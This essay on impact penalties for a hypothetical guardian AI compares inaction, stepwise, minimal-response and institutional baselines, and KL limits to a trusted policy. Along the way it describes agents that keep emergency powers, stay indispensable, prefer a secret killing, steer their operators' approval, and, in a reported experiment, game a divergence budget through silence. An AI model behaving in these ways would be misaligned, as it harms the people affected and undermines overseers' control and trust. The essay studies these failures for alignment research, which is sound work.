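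Rollouts also overstate the impact of any plan that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The forecast assumes that the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, so it leaves out whatever the agent would do to land safely. TurnTrout reports an early prediction that agents penalized this way would refuse plans in which a lapse would do serious damage, even when the whole plan would do none. Many rescues are like this. For example, a guardian might have to cut the ventilation before it lets the staff out through an airlock. The forecast for the first step has the staff trapped without air, so the guardian is penalized for deaths it doesn't intend to cause.

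Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's own policy instead, so that the staff get out in the forecast as they would in reality. But this makes it harder to penalize each effect only once. If a rescue takes ten steps and fails unless the guardian completes all of them, at every step the forecast with the guardian's policy ends without an epidemic, while the forecast with an idle guardian ends with one. The guardian would be penalized ten times for averting the same epidemic, unless the designers kept track of which effects it had already been penalized for.

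### Dangers already set in motion

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes a case in which rollouts give the agent the wrong incentive even when the forecast is perfect. The agent is going shopping, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the forecast includes a broken vase, so the agent incurs a penalty whether or not it intends to close the door behind it. Once it is outside, the baseline has changed, because doing nothing now means the door stays open and the vase breaks. Walking away therefore adds no further penalty, while closing the door would take an extra step and would not cancel the earlier penalty.

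The same happens with a car that has to drive along a straight road from A to B and keeps its speed by default once it has accelerated. Further on there is a red light, with a pedestrian on the crossing. The agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, because the car will hit the pedestrian if nobody brakes. After that, running the light is the default, so the agent gets no penalty for it and would probably get one for stopping. With the inaction baseline, the comparison would be with a street where the car never left A and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent would have a reason to brake.

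In both cases the agent is at least penalized once. But a guardian can cause harm without any penalty for it if it learns something after it has started. Suppose it sterilizes the laboratory by heating the building overnight, after the staff have left. It predicts that the building will be empty, so it is penalized only for the heat damage. An hour later it sees that a technician has gone back in. If it does nothing now, the heating will continue and the technician will die, so her death is part of the new baseline. The guardian wasn't penalized for the death when it switched on the heating, because it didn't expect it, and it isn't penalized now, because the death is in the baseline. It would be penalized for saving her. This happens because the baseline moves to whatever situation the agent is in, even one the agent has made dangerous, which is also why the agent accepted an unexpected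 shutdown.

Krakovna and her co-authors prefer the inaction baseline for this reason. The stepwise baseline removes every reason to undo an earlier action. This helps when the action was the rescue itself, but does harm when it was a step towards the rescue, such as turning on the heating.

### When doing nothing is the disaster

In the examples so far, a no-op is harmless until the agent has started something, but in many tasks it is never harmless. Lindner and colleagues consider their example of a car on the highway especially troubling for the stepwise baseline, in which the AI lets go of the wheel wherever the car happens to be and the car crashes. An inaction baseline that starts while the car is parked doesn't include that crash.

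Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any step would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

The opposite error appears with a road full of drivers. If each driver's impact is measured against doing nothing, the comparison is with a driver who has fallen unconscious at the wheel, so everyone has an enormous impact on the others just by driving normally. Comparing each driver with one who never left the garage avoids this, but then the roads in the comparison are empty, and everyone who drives is to blame for keeping the others from driving at 120 miles an hour.

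A standing guardian has the same problem as the driver whose normal driving counts as a huge impact. Suppose engineers can't repair the laboratory's containment, and the pathogen will get out unless the guardian adjusts the air pressure every minute. Without rollouts, the designers compare each minute of guarding with an escape, so the guardian is penalized for the full difference of 100 units every minute. Under a measure that counts gains as well as losses, it can lower that penalty by damaging the city. If the damage leaves only 60 units between the city and one that has suffered an epidemic, the penalty falls by 40 units a minute.

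With rollouts, the guardian is penalized very little for guarding. In one forecast, it adjusts the pressure once more and then does nothing, and the pathogen escapes a minute later. In the other, the pathogen escapes at once. The two forecasts soon look alike, and any harm that an epidemic would have caused anyway appears in both, so the guardian isn't penalized for it. Suppose the guardian takes over the power supply of the nearest hospital to run its pumps, and the hospital can no longer treat anyone. In both forecasts the epidemic overwhelms the hospital, so closing it adds no penalty. The same is true if the guardian confines people to their homes, empties the schools or ruins the city's trade, as long as the epidemic would have done so too. The worse the threat it holds back, the more harm it can do without a penalty, though it is still penalized for harm that an epidemic wouldn't do,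 such as demolishing buildings.

Rollouts can also make the guardian prefer a bad defence. Suppose it finds a way to repair the containment permanently. If it does so and then does nothing, there is no epidemic, so the repair counts as 100 units. If it instead keeps adjusting the pressure by hand, its penalty is zero, because Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at a single later moment, and by then the pathogen has escaped in both. The guardian thus has a reason to leave the containment broken and remain indispensable.

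The method of Krakovna and colleagues removes this preference, at least for an agent that plans over an unlimited future. They compare the forecasts at every later moment, with a discount γ per step, so each minute of guarding delays the escape by a minute and costs (1 − γ) · 100. If the designers discount the penalties at the same rate, the guardian's total is

100 · (1 − γ) · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 100

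which is what it pays for the repair. But it can still close the hospital at no cost.

The natural remedy is to replace the no-op with a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the car's default could be to follow the road, but note that this is hard to define without referring to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, though providing one takes a lot of work and isn't always possible. They say designers can't use impact penalties on tasks that need continuous control until somebody solves this problem. The guardian's equivalent of following the road would be to keep adjusting the pressure and do nothing else. Measured against that default, closing the hospital would count in full. But somebody has to write the default, and it doesn't specify how to respond when a different threat appears.

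One could also measure the agent against what people expected it to do. This gives sensible answers on the road. People expect other drivers to steer, so normal driving has almost no impact and falling unconscious has a large one. But expectations are hard to elicit, and one person may hold several at once. People surprised by what someone did often feel that they should have seen it coming. Expectations also adapt, so if the guardian has been running the hospital's power supply for a year, people will expect it to continue.

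### Measures that become the baseline

Even a well-written default changes as the guardian acts. The inaction baseline gave the guardian a reason to return emergency powers, but the stepwise baseline gives it a reason to keep them. Suppose that taking control of the locks in every laboratory counts as 10 units of impact. The penalty counts those units only once, because from the next step on, doing nothing means keeping the locks. Giving them back would be a new change and would add another 10 units. The guardian would therefore avoid a penalty by keeping the locks even if it had no further use for them.

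With this baseline, the guardian can accumulate power over several emergencies. If it takes one new power worth 10 units in each of ten emergencies, it ends up 100 units from where it started, but the designers never see a deviation larger than 10, because each new baseline already includes the powers from earlier emergencies. With a penalty per unit of deviation, the guardian is at least penalized for each new power when it takes it. A cap on the deviation from the latest baseline would never stop the accumulation.

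TurnTrout's 2018 design contains a partial answer. It gives the agent a fixed budget for the penalties of each plan. He noticed that an agent that replans at every step will not count the penalties it has already incurred. In his example, pressing a button brings a penalty of 0.1 and may earn 0.5 points, so the agent never plans to press it more than five times. But if its presses keep failing, it makes a new plan after each one and presses the button indefinitely. His remedy is to keep a running total of past penalties over a long period, such as a hundred years.

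A running total limits how much power a guardian can accumulate but gives it no reason to return any, since every change adds to the total. TurnTrout regards this as an advantage, because an agent can't make up for one impact with another. But a guardian that has used up its budget on the first few emergencies can't respond to the next one, even if it is willing to return all the power it took. The designers would have to raise the budget, and the guardian would keep the power it already had.

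The agent can influence its own baseline because each action changes it, so a plan may also look better or worse depending on when the agent evaluates it.

### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Krakovna proposed restarting the inaction baseline at each reward, to try to keep the advantages of both inaction baselines. The driver who has set out for B then has a reason to brake at the red light. The last reward came at A, so in the comparison world the driver never set out and the pedestrian is alive. The agent that lifts the vase off the conveyor belt still has no reason to put it back.

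The designers still need inaction rollouts, but only when the baseline restarts and at the end of the task. Otherwise the agent could reach the store and collect its reward before the wind knocked over the vase, and the new baseline would include the open door. With a rollout at the restart, the agent is penalized for the vase that is about to break, so it has a reason to close the door on the way out.

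The guardian has no reason to give up powers that it still holds when the baseline restarts. But if the designers give the reward only once the danger has passed, the guardian can lower its penalty by returning the other laboratories' locks before then. The designers can therefore time the reward to make the guardian give up its emergency powers, which they couldn't do with the stepwise baseline. The averted epidemic still adds to the penalty through the rollout, so the reward has to be large enough to outweigh that part of the penalty.

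The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the agent gets none for partial progress. Guarding against a catastrophe doesn't fit these assumptions well. If the designers reward the guardian for every day without an escape, the baseline restarts every day, and the guardian's measures from yesterday become part of today's default, much as they do with the stepwise baseline. If they reward it only once every ten years, they have to forecast what would happen over ten years of inaction. Until the reward arrives, the guardian also has the same reason as before to let the epidemic happen after all, unless the reward depends on no epidemic having occurred.

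Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise that doesn't depend on rewards. The agent chooses a plan for a fixed period, and the designers compare the whole plan with doing nothing for that period. The agent then has a reason to clean up after itself within the period but not to reverse changes from long ago. Naiff and Goel think even unwanted offsetting may do little harm over a short time. That is plausible when the agent has only saved a vase, but if a guardian AI stops an epidemic and then undoes its rescue on the last day of a month-long plan, it causes an epidemic.

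Neither compromise helps the guardian that adjusts the air pressure every minute. The guardian in the forecast does nothing and the pathogen escapes, whether the forecast starts a minute ago, at the last reward or at the beginning of the month. The longer the forecast has been running, the further the epidemic has spread in it, and the more harm the real guardian can do without a penalty.

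## The smallest sufficient response as baseline

Under the minimal-response baseline, the default is the lowest-impact response that would stop the threat with at least a stated probability. The designers penalize the AI only for departing from the world that this response would produce. They use this rule because a default written in advance doesn't help against a threat that nobody expected.

With p as the required probability, the rule has two steps:

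m = the response with the smallest footprint among those with P(threat stopped) ≥ p

total reward = r − λ · d(s, sₘ)

Here sₘ is the state the world would be in if the AI had carried out m. The response m is a complete plan, so it covers both how the AI stops the threat and what it does afterward.

Picking the response with the least impact requires its own reference world. The world as it would have been if the containment had never failed is a better reference than the forecast in which the AI does nothing, because that forecast contains the epidemic and would favour responses that offset the rescue. A clean rescue comes very close to the world without the failure, and the remaining difference is its footprint. Designers can remove a mechanical fault from a forecast fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to remove the causes of a war.

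The figures are the same as before: 2 units for sealing the building, 10 for closing every similar laboratory in the world and 100 for the epidemic. Suppose that both measures reach the required probability, so the baseline is the sealed building, and that the guardian earns 10 points for any plan that reaches that probability. With λ at 1, sealing the building scores 10, closing the laboratories scores at most 2, doing nothing scores −102, and sealing the building and unlocking it a week later scores −92. Sealing the building and leaving it sealed is the best plan at every λ above zero, so the designers no longer have to set λ within a narrow range.

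### Force that adjusts to the threat

A guardian measured this way may use as much force as it needs to stop the threat. If only a city-wide quarantine reaches the required probability, the quarantine is the baseline and the guardian incurs no penalty for it. If sealing one building would be enough, the guardian is penalized for the quarantine's extra impact. A fixed cap can't adjust to the threat, because designers have to set it before they know how large the threat will be.

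The rule also removes several faults of the inaction baselines. A guardian that takes control of the laboratories' locks and returns it afterwards leaves a smaller footprint than one that keeps it. The baseline response therefore includes returning control, and a guardian that doesn't is penalized. A guardian that has to adjust the air pressure every minute is now also penalized if it closes the nearby hospital, because the hospital stays open in the baseline.

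The general idea is older than the problem of guardians. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described an impact penalty as a preference for reaching goals with minimal side effects, or as a limited budget of impact. Yudkowsky comes closer to the present rule in *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital. He wants an AI that does its task with as little impact as possible, so that an AI told to fill a cauldron fills it without creating an army of self-copying broomsticks to make sure. But he measures impact from a world in which the AI does nothing, so his measure has the offsetting problem.

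### Pink cars and a nuclear plant

One proposal for the AI that paints all cars pink was to exempt from the impact penalty any consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Yudkowsky tests this proposal on an AI told to shut down a nuclear power plant. If most quick shutdowns released a little radioactivity, the proposal would exempt the release. People would want the AI to take extra care to prevent any release, rather than aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown.

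The minimal-response baseline compares the AI with the least disruptive way of doing the task instead of the most common one. The least disruptive way to paint a car uses ordinary paint. People notice the colour in that baseline too, so their noticing adds nothing to the penalty, but using self-copying paint would increase it greatly. For the plant, the baseline is the cleanest shutdown that works reliably, and a release counts in full even if nearly every other method would have caused one.

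Getting the AI to take extra precautions is harder. Suppose it can fetch a spare cooling pump that cuts the chance of a release from 1% to 0.1%. If the deviation measure is the mass of displaced material, a small release counts for little, and moving a heavy pump may count for more. The baseline response then leaves out the pump, and the AI is penalized for fetching it. The designers can prevent this by counting a release as a failure of the task, so that p applies to shutting down the plant without a release, but this works only for dangers they remember to specify.

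### Danger in the plan and danger in the thinking

The best-known call for a minimal response in AI alignment is about the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can do. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, assumes that every small increase in an AGI's power makes it a little more dangerous. He concludes that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps later AGIs from destroying the world a few months afterward. He expects even this plan to be a powerful act, because otherwise people could have done it without an AGI.

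He uses "least dangerous" for the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if another plan has fewer risky-looking actions. He thinks searching for strategies in one field is safer than searching every field at once, so he would make the wide search rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission.

This standard and a measure of footprint can rank the same actions differently. A guardian that seals a building itself has to understand doors, alarms and air flow. If it tries to get the director to seal the building instead, it might search for the words most likely to move her. Her decision might disturb the world less than doors that lock without warning, but an AI that works out how to steer people has learned something it can also use on its operators. An impact penalty covers the AI's effects on the world, so it doesn't count this danger until the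 AI acts on it. Designers who accept Yudkowsky's principle would have to restrict the search itself, for instance by allowing the guardian to give the director the facts but nothing chosen for its persuasive effect.

### Raising the budget until a useful plan appears

Alex Turner has proposed a way to find a modest plan without knowing its size beforehand. The designers start with an impact budget so small that the AI's best plan is to do nothing. They raise it in small steps and stop as soon as the AI finds a plan that accomplishes the task. If the budget limits the footprint, and the AI's score is its probability of stopping the threat, this procedure finds the minimal response. The first budget at which a plan reaches p is the smallest footprint with which any plan can reach it.

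Turner's case for the safety of this procedure assumes an impact measure that rates catastrophic plans as much larger than reasonable ones. He works mainly with a penalty, where the AI maximizes its score minus its impact divided by a number R, so raising R weakens the penalty. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1 unit, that the best of them scores 0.3 more than the worst, and that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10 units. By the time R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3, the extra 0.3 points make up for the penalty on 1 unit of impact, and the AI chooses a good plan. A catastrophe can score at most 1 point more than doing nothing, so the AI won't choose one until R passes 10. The designers could therefore triple R after they should have seen a good plan and still not reach a catastrophe.

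They need only rough estimates of these quantities, not a list of every plan. They also need a safe place to start, since a wide gap doesn't help if the first value of R is already beyond it. Turner suggests starting R at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

If a guardian's impact is measured against inaction, the two plans have almost the same impact. Averting the epidemic by sealing the building has an impact of 102 units, and averting it by closing every similar laboratory has an impact of 110. If the closure is the catastrophe the designers want to avoid, it has 1.08 times the impact of the plan they want. With a difference of 0.3 points between reasonable plans, Turner's argument needs a ratio above 3.3, so it gives no guarantee in this case.

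Counting only footprints restores much of the gap. The two plans then have 2 and 10 units, a ratio of 5, and the designers can raise R by half beyond the point where the good plan should have appeared. But if the smallest response that would stop the pathogen is a quarantine with a footprint of 8 units, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the guarantee disappears again. The largest threats may leave the least room between the response people want and the response they fear. Designers would then have to rely on small steps and on reviewing each plan before the AI carries it out, which takes time that an emergency may not allow.

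### Necessity in the law on police force

The law has long applied a rule of this kind to people who may have to use force. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), police and other law enforcement officials must, as far as possible, try non-violent means first. They may use force only if other means "remain ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". They may fire at people only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. When dispersing a violent assembly, they may use firearms only to the minimum extent necessary.

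This rule has the same two parts as the minimal-response baseline: a test of whether a measure would work, and a preference for the mildest measure that passes. It contains no number, but an officer can often do without one by trying a mild measure and going further if it fails. A guardian can do the same when there is time. It could warn the director, seal the building if she hasn't acted within an hour, and ask for a quarantine if anyone has left in the meantime. Usually only the warning would be needed, so the expected footprint is small, but the probability of success is that of the whole sequence. The smallest sufficient response will therefore often be a staged plan. If the pathogen would escape within a minute, the guardian may get only one attempt. The principles make a similar allowance for officers, who must give a warning before they shoot unless the warning would put lives at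 risk or be pointless.

The law also covers preparation for emergencies. Governments should give officers as broad a range of means as possible, and the United Nations (2019), in guidance on less-lethal weapons, warns that officers who carry only a baton and a firearm may face, and cause, greater risks. An officer with few tools may need to use more force to stop the same threat. Similarly, if a guardian can only cut the power to a whole district, that may be its smallest sufficient response. Designers can shrink the baseline by connecting the guardian to the building's locks, its ventilation and the director's telephone before anything goes wrong.

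### Parts of a formal definition

No published work seems to define an impact penalty relative to the smallest sufficient response. Marklund and colleagues describe the field's usual baseline as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Krakovna and colleagues define the inaction baseline as the result of following some baseline policy, and they choose the policy that always does nothing. Designers could replace that policy with the smallest sufficient response.

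The rule for choosing that response resembles rules in automated planning, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues define a change-minimizing plan as one that reaches the goal and ends at least as close to the initial state as any other plan that reaches it. In their setting the outcomes of actions are certain, so the definition needs no p. Measuring from the initial state also works there because nothing else changes while the agent acts. In a world that does change, a guardian that measured from the initial state would favour responses that also delay elections and railways.

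*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) counts the facts that differ between the beginning and end of a plan. In its example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two plans take equally few actions, but one leaves the truck somewhere new and changes 6 facts, while the other returns it to where it started and changes 4. The paper's program weighs this count against action costs, so the plan it chooses is not always the least disruptive one.

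They also offer a faster method of counting, which adds a penalty each time an action moves something away from its initial state and doesn't subtract it when the agent puts the thing back. They treat this as a loss of accuracy, but for a guardian it could be an improvement. If the guardian quarantines a city for a month and then lifts the quarantine, comparing the beginning with the end might show almost no impact, whereas the running count would include the whole month people spent indoors.

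### How likely is likely enough

Mathematicians and computer scientists have a way to express "sufficient, then smallest". *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks several objectives by priority and gives each one, except the last, a threshold beyond which doing better brings no benefit. A guardian's first objective would be to stop the threat with probability at least p, and its second to keep its impact small. Once it reached p, it would gain nothing by closing more laboratories to get nearer to certainty.

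A drawback of the same ordering is that it sets no limit on the footprint needed to raise the probability to p. It excludes any response that falls just short, so a slightly higher p can move the baseline from sealing one building to something far bigger. If no response reaches p, the baseline doesn't exist.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a relative requirement, so at least one plan always qualifies. The agent works out how well it could do its task if side effects didn't matter, and may then give up a given amount of that performance, called the slack, to reduce them. For example, a robot pushing a box across a room dirties a rug on the way. A user may want it to go around the rug, but may put up with some dirt if the detour takes ten times as long.

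The method is meant only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. That limit matters for a guardian because its slack would be measured from the best conceivable defence, which may be to take over every laboratory in the world. If a takeover makes success nearly certain, a slack of a few percentage points could rule out everything gentler. Requiring an absolute probability of success p avoids this problem, but the guardian then needs a fallback for cases where no option reaches p. It could report its best options and let people choose.

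Someone has to choose p, because it can't be derived mathematically. Designers could avoid this by weighing each extra point of probability against the extra footprint, but then they would have to put a number on how bad the catastrophe would be, which is the difficulty they had with λ. The people who would suffer the epidemic are mostly the people who would live under the quarantine, so a public authority has a better claim to set p than the company that built the guardian. It should set p in advance for each kind of threat, because frightened people tend to ask for more certainty than they would otherwise think worth the footprint. The United Nations principles of 1990 similarly require governments to adopt rules on force and allow no departure from the principles in a public emergency.

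Even with a fixed p, the AI's own forecast decides which responses are sufficient. Suppose the director would act on a warning nine times in ten, but the guardian thinks she would ignore it half the time. The warning then no longer counts as sufficient, and sealing the building becomes the baseline. A guardian that overrates every danger therefore gets a larger baseline without breaking any rule. Some courts judge police officers by what a reasonable officer would have believed. Designers could similarly take the forecast from people or from a separate system, at least when there is time to ask.

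### Who lists the options

The rule picks the smallest response from a list, so the result depends on who writes the list. If people write it, they will leave out some responses. Suppose they include sealing the building and quarantining the city but forget that the guardian could close a single valve. Sealing the building becomes the baseline, and a guardian that closes the valve and leaves the doors open is penalized for doing less than the baseline. The designers can fix this by letting any smaller response that reaches p replace the baseline, but then the guardian is adding to the list.

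If the AI writes the whole list, it will consider more options than people can imagine or check. The Arbital article warns that an AI told to minimize impact may do so in a way nobody wanted, in the extreme case by freezing all the matter in the universe. It also warns that when a penalty blocks an AI's preferred plan, the next best plan may be a similar one that the definition of impact fails to cover. Both dangers increase as the AI becomes more capable and has more options.

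People and the AI can share the work. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes no feature its users might care about. It carries out such a plan if it finds one, and otherwise asks a person which of a few features it may change, then plans again. A guardian could start by treating the other laboratories, the city's roads and the hospital's power supply as off limits. It would ask its operators for permission to affect one of them only if no plan confined to the building reached p. This also fits Yudkowsky's advice to make wide searches rare and subject to permission.

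The method has two weaknesses. In a later version, the agent stops work if it can't avoid side effects, so a guardian in that position would let the pathogen escape. And an AI that expects to ask for permission again has a reason to influence what its operators will permit. Yudkowsky lists this as a problem with any scheme in which programmers approve consequences, and says designers would have to build the AI not to prefer approval.

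### When the smallest response is a secret killing

Suppose a technician plans to carry the pathogen out of the laboratory. The guardian could alert the police, which would lead to an arrest, a trial, months of news reports and perhaps new laws for laboratories everywhere. Or it could kill the technician in a way that looks like a natural death. Under a measure that counts changes, the killing might well be the smaller response, because little else would change. The killing would then be the baseline, and the guardian would be penalized for calling the police.

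A different deviation measure, from Klassen and colleagues, can help. It counts the goals that others could have reached before the agent acted but can't reach afterwards. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route cuts the animals off from three goals, while a plan that includes cleaning up some of the oil cuts them off from one. A dead technician can't reach any goal, so the killing counts heavily on this measure.

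But the measure adds up goals across people. Say the technician has 1,000 goals on the list, and the arrest leads to closures that prevent 2,000 people from reaching one goal each, such as getting a job they wanted. Killing the technician is then the smaller response again. Klassen and colleagues allow a weight for each goal, and a high enough weight on staying alive would reverse the result, but whoever sets the weights then decides how many lost jobs equal a life.

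Police law avoids the problem because it ranks responses by the harm they do to people and attaches duties to the use of force. Under the United Nations principles, officers who injure or kill someone must report it promptly and make sure that relatives are told as soon as possible. Independent authorities must be able to review the case, and the dead person's dependants must have access to an independent process. An impact penalty discourages these steps, since telling the family changes more than staying silent does. Designers could therefore require every response on the list to include its own disclosure. The killing would then likely have a larger impact than the arrest, because it would bring an inquiry, public outrage and probably a demand to switch the guardian off.

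Disclosure doesn't help when the smallest sufficient response is openly terrible. Necessity alone would permit that response, so the United Nations' 2019 guidance separately requires force to be proportionate to the threat, even when nothing milder would work. For example, officers may not use force that is likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey an order.

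The minimal-response baseline has no such ceiling. If the epidemic would change the world by 100 units and the only response that reaches p has a footprint of 150, that response still becomes the baseline, and the guardian incurs no penalty for it. Designers could exclude any response that does more harm than it prevents, but they would need to measure harm as well as change. If no responses remained, the guardian would warn its operators and leave the decision to them.

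## A competent human institution's response as baseline

Health agencies, police forces and military cyber commands already deal with emergencies. Their laws and habits settle many of the questions that the smallest sufficient response leaves to designers, such as how certain of success to be and whom to inform. The institutional baseline borrows those answers. Designers forecast what a competent institution would have done about the same threat, and the AI incurs a penalty for departing from the world which that response would have produced:

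total reward = r − λ · d(s, sₕ)

Here sₕ is the state of the world after the institution's response. Suppose a health agency that knew about the failing containment would seal the laboratory and ask its forty workers to stay at home for two weeks. Sealing the building counts as 2 units, as before, and isolating the staff adds 1. The guardian again earns 10 points for stopping the leak, and λ is 1. If it does what the agency would have done, it scores 10. If it seals the building but leaves the staff alone, it scores 9. Closing every similar laboratory in the world, with a footprint of 10 units, scores at most 3. Doing nothing scores about −103, because the agency would have taken both measures and prevented the epidemic.

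### Force that people already accept

The best argument for this baseline is that it permits force without requiring anyone to work out from first principles how much is right. Most countries let health officials isolate infected people and let police break down doors, under laws that parliaments can change. A guardian measured against this baseline can use similar force, and it incurs a large penalty if it stands by while a pathogen escapes.

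The baseline also includes the steps that hold people to account. A health agency that discovered the technician's plan to carry the pathogen out would call the police, so the arrest, trial and news reports are in the baseline and add nothing to the penalty. Secretly killing him would be penalized both for the absence of those events and for the death. Under the minimal-response baseline, the killing could count as a smaller change than the arrest.

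The baseline also includes the end of emergency powers. If the agency would have controlled the laboratories' locks for a month, the owners control them again in the baseline's second month, and a guardian that still controls the locks at that point incurs a penalty.

### Reference points in which somebody acts

Researchers have suggested several other baselines in which someone acts sensibly instead of doing nothing, and each has a feature that the institutional baseline needs.

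The idea of measuring drivers against what other people expect of them comes from Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher. He was trying to describe what people mean by impact, and had no strong opinion about which baseline a penalty should use to prevent catastrophes. But a guardian, like a driver, has a job that people expect it to do. We can also find out much more easily what people expect of a fire brigade or a health agency than of an individual, because we can consult laws, manuals and past conduct.

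Turner has suggested replacing the no-op in the stepwise baseline with a simpler trained policy (a rule for choosing actions). The simple policy would represent what normally happens, and the AI would learn to improve on it. For a guardian, designers could train the simple policy on how health agencies have handled leaks.

Turner's suggestion would remove some of the faults that the no-op causes. If a technician went back into the laboratory while the guardian was heating it, an agency official who took over the controls would turn off the heat, so the guardian would incur a penalty for leaving it on. An official who took over while the guardian still controlled every laboratory's locks would give back control, so the guardian would also incur a penalty for keeping it.

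Lindner and colleagues propose an expert-written safe policy for continuous control. Experts could also write the baseline for an institution's response, and for many emergencies, contingency plans already contain part of it. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, instead of single courses of events. This suits institutions because an agency that faced the same leak twice wouldn't respond in exactly the same way, and the guardian shouldn't be penalized for differences due to chance.

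Marklund and colleagues describe a closely related baseline that Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. In her setting the AI can hand any decision to a human, and the baseline is how well things would go on average if it always did so. Because she compares how good the results are, an AI that saved more people than the human could have would count as better. An impact penalty measures distance from the baseline, so it would penalize the same AI for the difference. The drawback of Kosoy's version is that someone has to define which results are better.

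The human in her baseline also has the AI's sensors and tools. A health official at the guardian's controls can shut a ventilation valve in a second, much faster than one who has to send an inspector. Designers who use the institutional baseline have to decide which official they mean.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

All these proposals depend on knowing what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied what happens when an AI has to stay close to a policy that another program has learned by imitating people. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers also use to keep a language model near its original behaviour while they train it with rewards. For a single decision it is

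KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / β(a))

where π(a) is the probability that the AI takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the reference policy takes it. Roughly, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence an observer would expect to gather, from watching the AI, that it was the AI acting and not the reference policy.

Suppose that in a leak like this one the agency seals the building 80% of the time, quarantines the city nearly all the rest of the time, and takes control of every laboratory in the world once in a million times. A guardian that always seals the building has a divergence of 0.22 from the agency, one that always quarantines the city has a divergence of 1.6, and one that always takes control of the laboratories has a divergence of 13.8. A cap of 5 rules out always taking control, but it still allows a guardian to do so with a probability of about 41%. Reducing that probability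 to about 1% would require a cap of 0.1. If the agency would never take control, any guardian that might do so has an infinite divergence, so every cap rules it out.

Cohen and colleagues show that a simpler measure, subtracting one set of probabilities from the other, works much worse. If the guardian is allowed to move 5 percentage points of probability, it will move them all to the action with the highest reward, even if the agency would never take that action.

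Designers who use a human agency as the baseline don't have the agency's policy, only a model that has learned to predict the agency from its past conduct. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful model gives some probability to actions the agency would never take, because the records don't rule them out. A reward-seeking AI can then choose those actions. For example, if the agency would never poison a reservoir but the model gives this a one-in-a-thousand chance, the AI can poison one at a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the model, although its divergence from the agency is infinite.

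Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for this can stay small however much data the model has. Their proof starts with any theory of how the agency behaves and constructs a second theory, in which the agency behaves the same way until a certain event first happens and from then on does whatever earns the AI the most reward. If the event has never happened, the records fit both theories equally well. The model gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions, but the second theory's description is longer only by the text needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans.

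If that text takes 20 bits, the twin theory keeps about a millionth of the original's weight. An AI that waits for the event and then pursues its reward without restraint diverges from the model by at most about 14, however long it continues. More records help only if they leave no simple event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is a serious problem for a guardian AI, because people will need it most when something happens for the first time.

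Another experiment used a language model called Mixtral as the reference policy. An AI built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies were, and higher ratings earned the AI more reward. The AI's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation couldn't exceed a budget, which was 10 in some runs and 20 in others. With the larger budget, the AI learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated its empty replies as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The AI used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence.

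With a budget of 10, the AI could not make the student fall silent, but it left many of its own answers empty. Another language model compared the transcripts and judged Mixtral the better teacher 85% of the time against the AI with a budget of 10, and 89% against the one with a budget of 20. A budget of 10 lets an AI do with certainty what Mixtral would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep saying nothing even that often in the conversations Mixtral learned from.

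The silences were no less frequent in longer conversations, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per step. For a guardian that operates for ten years, a small daily allowance of divergence would add up to a large total.

The experiment shows that an AI can steer its reference policy into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It does not confirm that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple to describe, which the argument also assumes. The theorem applies to an idealized predictor that nobody can build.

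Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious model. It takes every theory of the agency that remains plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and asks people for help with the leftover probability. Suppose one theory gives 0.9 to sealing the building and 0.1 to quarantining the city, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious model gives 0.6 to sealing the building and 0.1 to the quarantine, and asks for help with the remaining 0.3. If one of the theories is true, an AI that stays close to this model is at least as close to the agency as it is to the model.

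Nobody has tested this, because nobody knows how to compute such a model for a realistic system. The AI would ask for help less often as it learned more, but it would ask again in a new kind of emergency, possibly when there was no time for an answer.

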